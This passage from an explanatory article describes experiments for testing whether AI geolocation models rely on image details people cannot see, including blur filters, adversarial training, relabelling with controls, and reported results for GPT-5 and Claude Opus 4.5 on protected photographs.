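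A larger gap would be harder to interpret, because adversarial training has side effects. In one test on object recognition, it lowered accuracy on pictures with added fog from 85.7 to 55.3 percent. Haze and soft differences in colour are visible cues to location, so an adversarially trained geolocator might lose those as well as any invisible ones. It would also need more training photographs, since it has less information to learn from in each one. A tester could reduce the problem by training separate copies against changes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. If accuracy fell at one step, far below what people can see, that would be better evidence of invisible features than a drop that appeared only at eight.

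Filtering out fine detail is simpler and can be used on commercial models. But blurring a photograph also removes distant signs and bollards, which people use. The tester should therefore have expert players locate the same filtered photographs, and look for a filter that lowers the model's accuracy but not theirs. Training a model on filtered photographs would also help, since an ordinary model might lose accuracy simply because it wasn't trained on blurred ones.

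Wang and colleagues ran something close to a filter test, although they designed it to see whether their protection would survive image processing. They took both protected and unprotected photographs and either shrank and compressed them or passed them through a diffusion model, which removes faint patterns by adding noise and redrawing the picture. The table gives the percentage of guesses that fell within each distance of the true location, counting only photographs for which the model named a location.

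| Model | Treatment of unprotected photographs | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 23 | 65 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | Shrinking and compression | 22 | 52 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | Redrawing | 8 | 35 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 33 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Shrinking and compression | 32 | 64 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Redrawing | 23 | 54 | 96 |

Both models could still find the right part of California after the photographs were redrawn, so they probably don't need faint patterns for that. They became worse at finding the town and the street, but redrawing can garble small lettering and house details, and no people tried to locate the redrawn photographs. The decline could therefore be entirely due to changes in visible details.

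Detail can also be faint without being fine. Blurring would not remove a tint of one brightness step across the whole sky, for example, so a filter test that found no effect would rule out invisible texture but not an invisible tint. GeoShield's alterations remained effective after heavy blurring, so at least some of what they changed was broad.

The reverse test would train a geolocator on only the detail that people can't make out. Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks could tell which collection a picture came from using only the detail that resizing removes, so such a geolocator might well beat chance. The test photographs would need to come from different equipment than the training photographs, so that the geolocator couldn't succeed by recognizing cameras instead of places. Success would show that the information exists in photographs, but not that ordinary geolocators use it. To check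 whether they do, a tester could swap the fine detail between photographs from two countries, confirm that people notice no change, and see whether the model's guess matches the country of the detail or of the scene.

The strictest test of the claim would be to repeat the relabelling experiment with places, since Ilyas and colleagues ran it only on objects and animals. A tester would alter each training photograph slightly until a standard geolocator assigned it to another country, label it with that country, and train a new network on the result. All photographs from one country should get the same new label, so that visible evidence points to the wrong country, and the two countries should look nothing alike. If Norwegian photographs were labelled "Sweden", the new network could learn from their birches and red wooden houses, which are also good evidence for Sweden.

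Two controls come from the 2019 debate. In the first, a new network trained on alterations of Nakkiran's kind, which fool only one network, should learn almost nothing about real places. The second, like Wallace's test, trains a network on a geolocator's ordinary mistakes to measure how much it can learn from wrong country labels when the photographs are unaltered. Guessing among 50 countries would be right 2 percent of the time. If the network in the main test scored well above 2 percent, and well above both controls, on unaltered photographs from unfamiliar cameras, it would have learned real signs of place from changes that people can't see.
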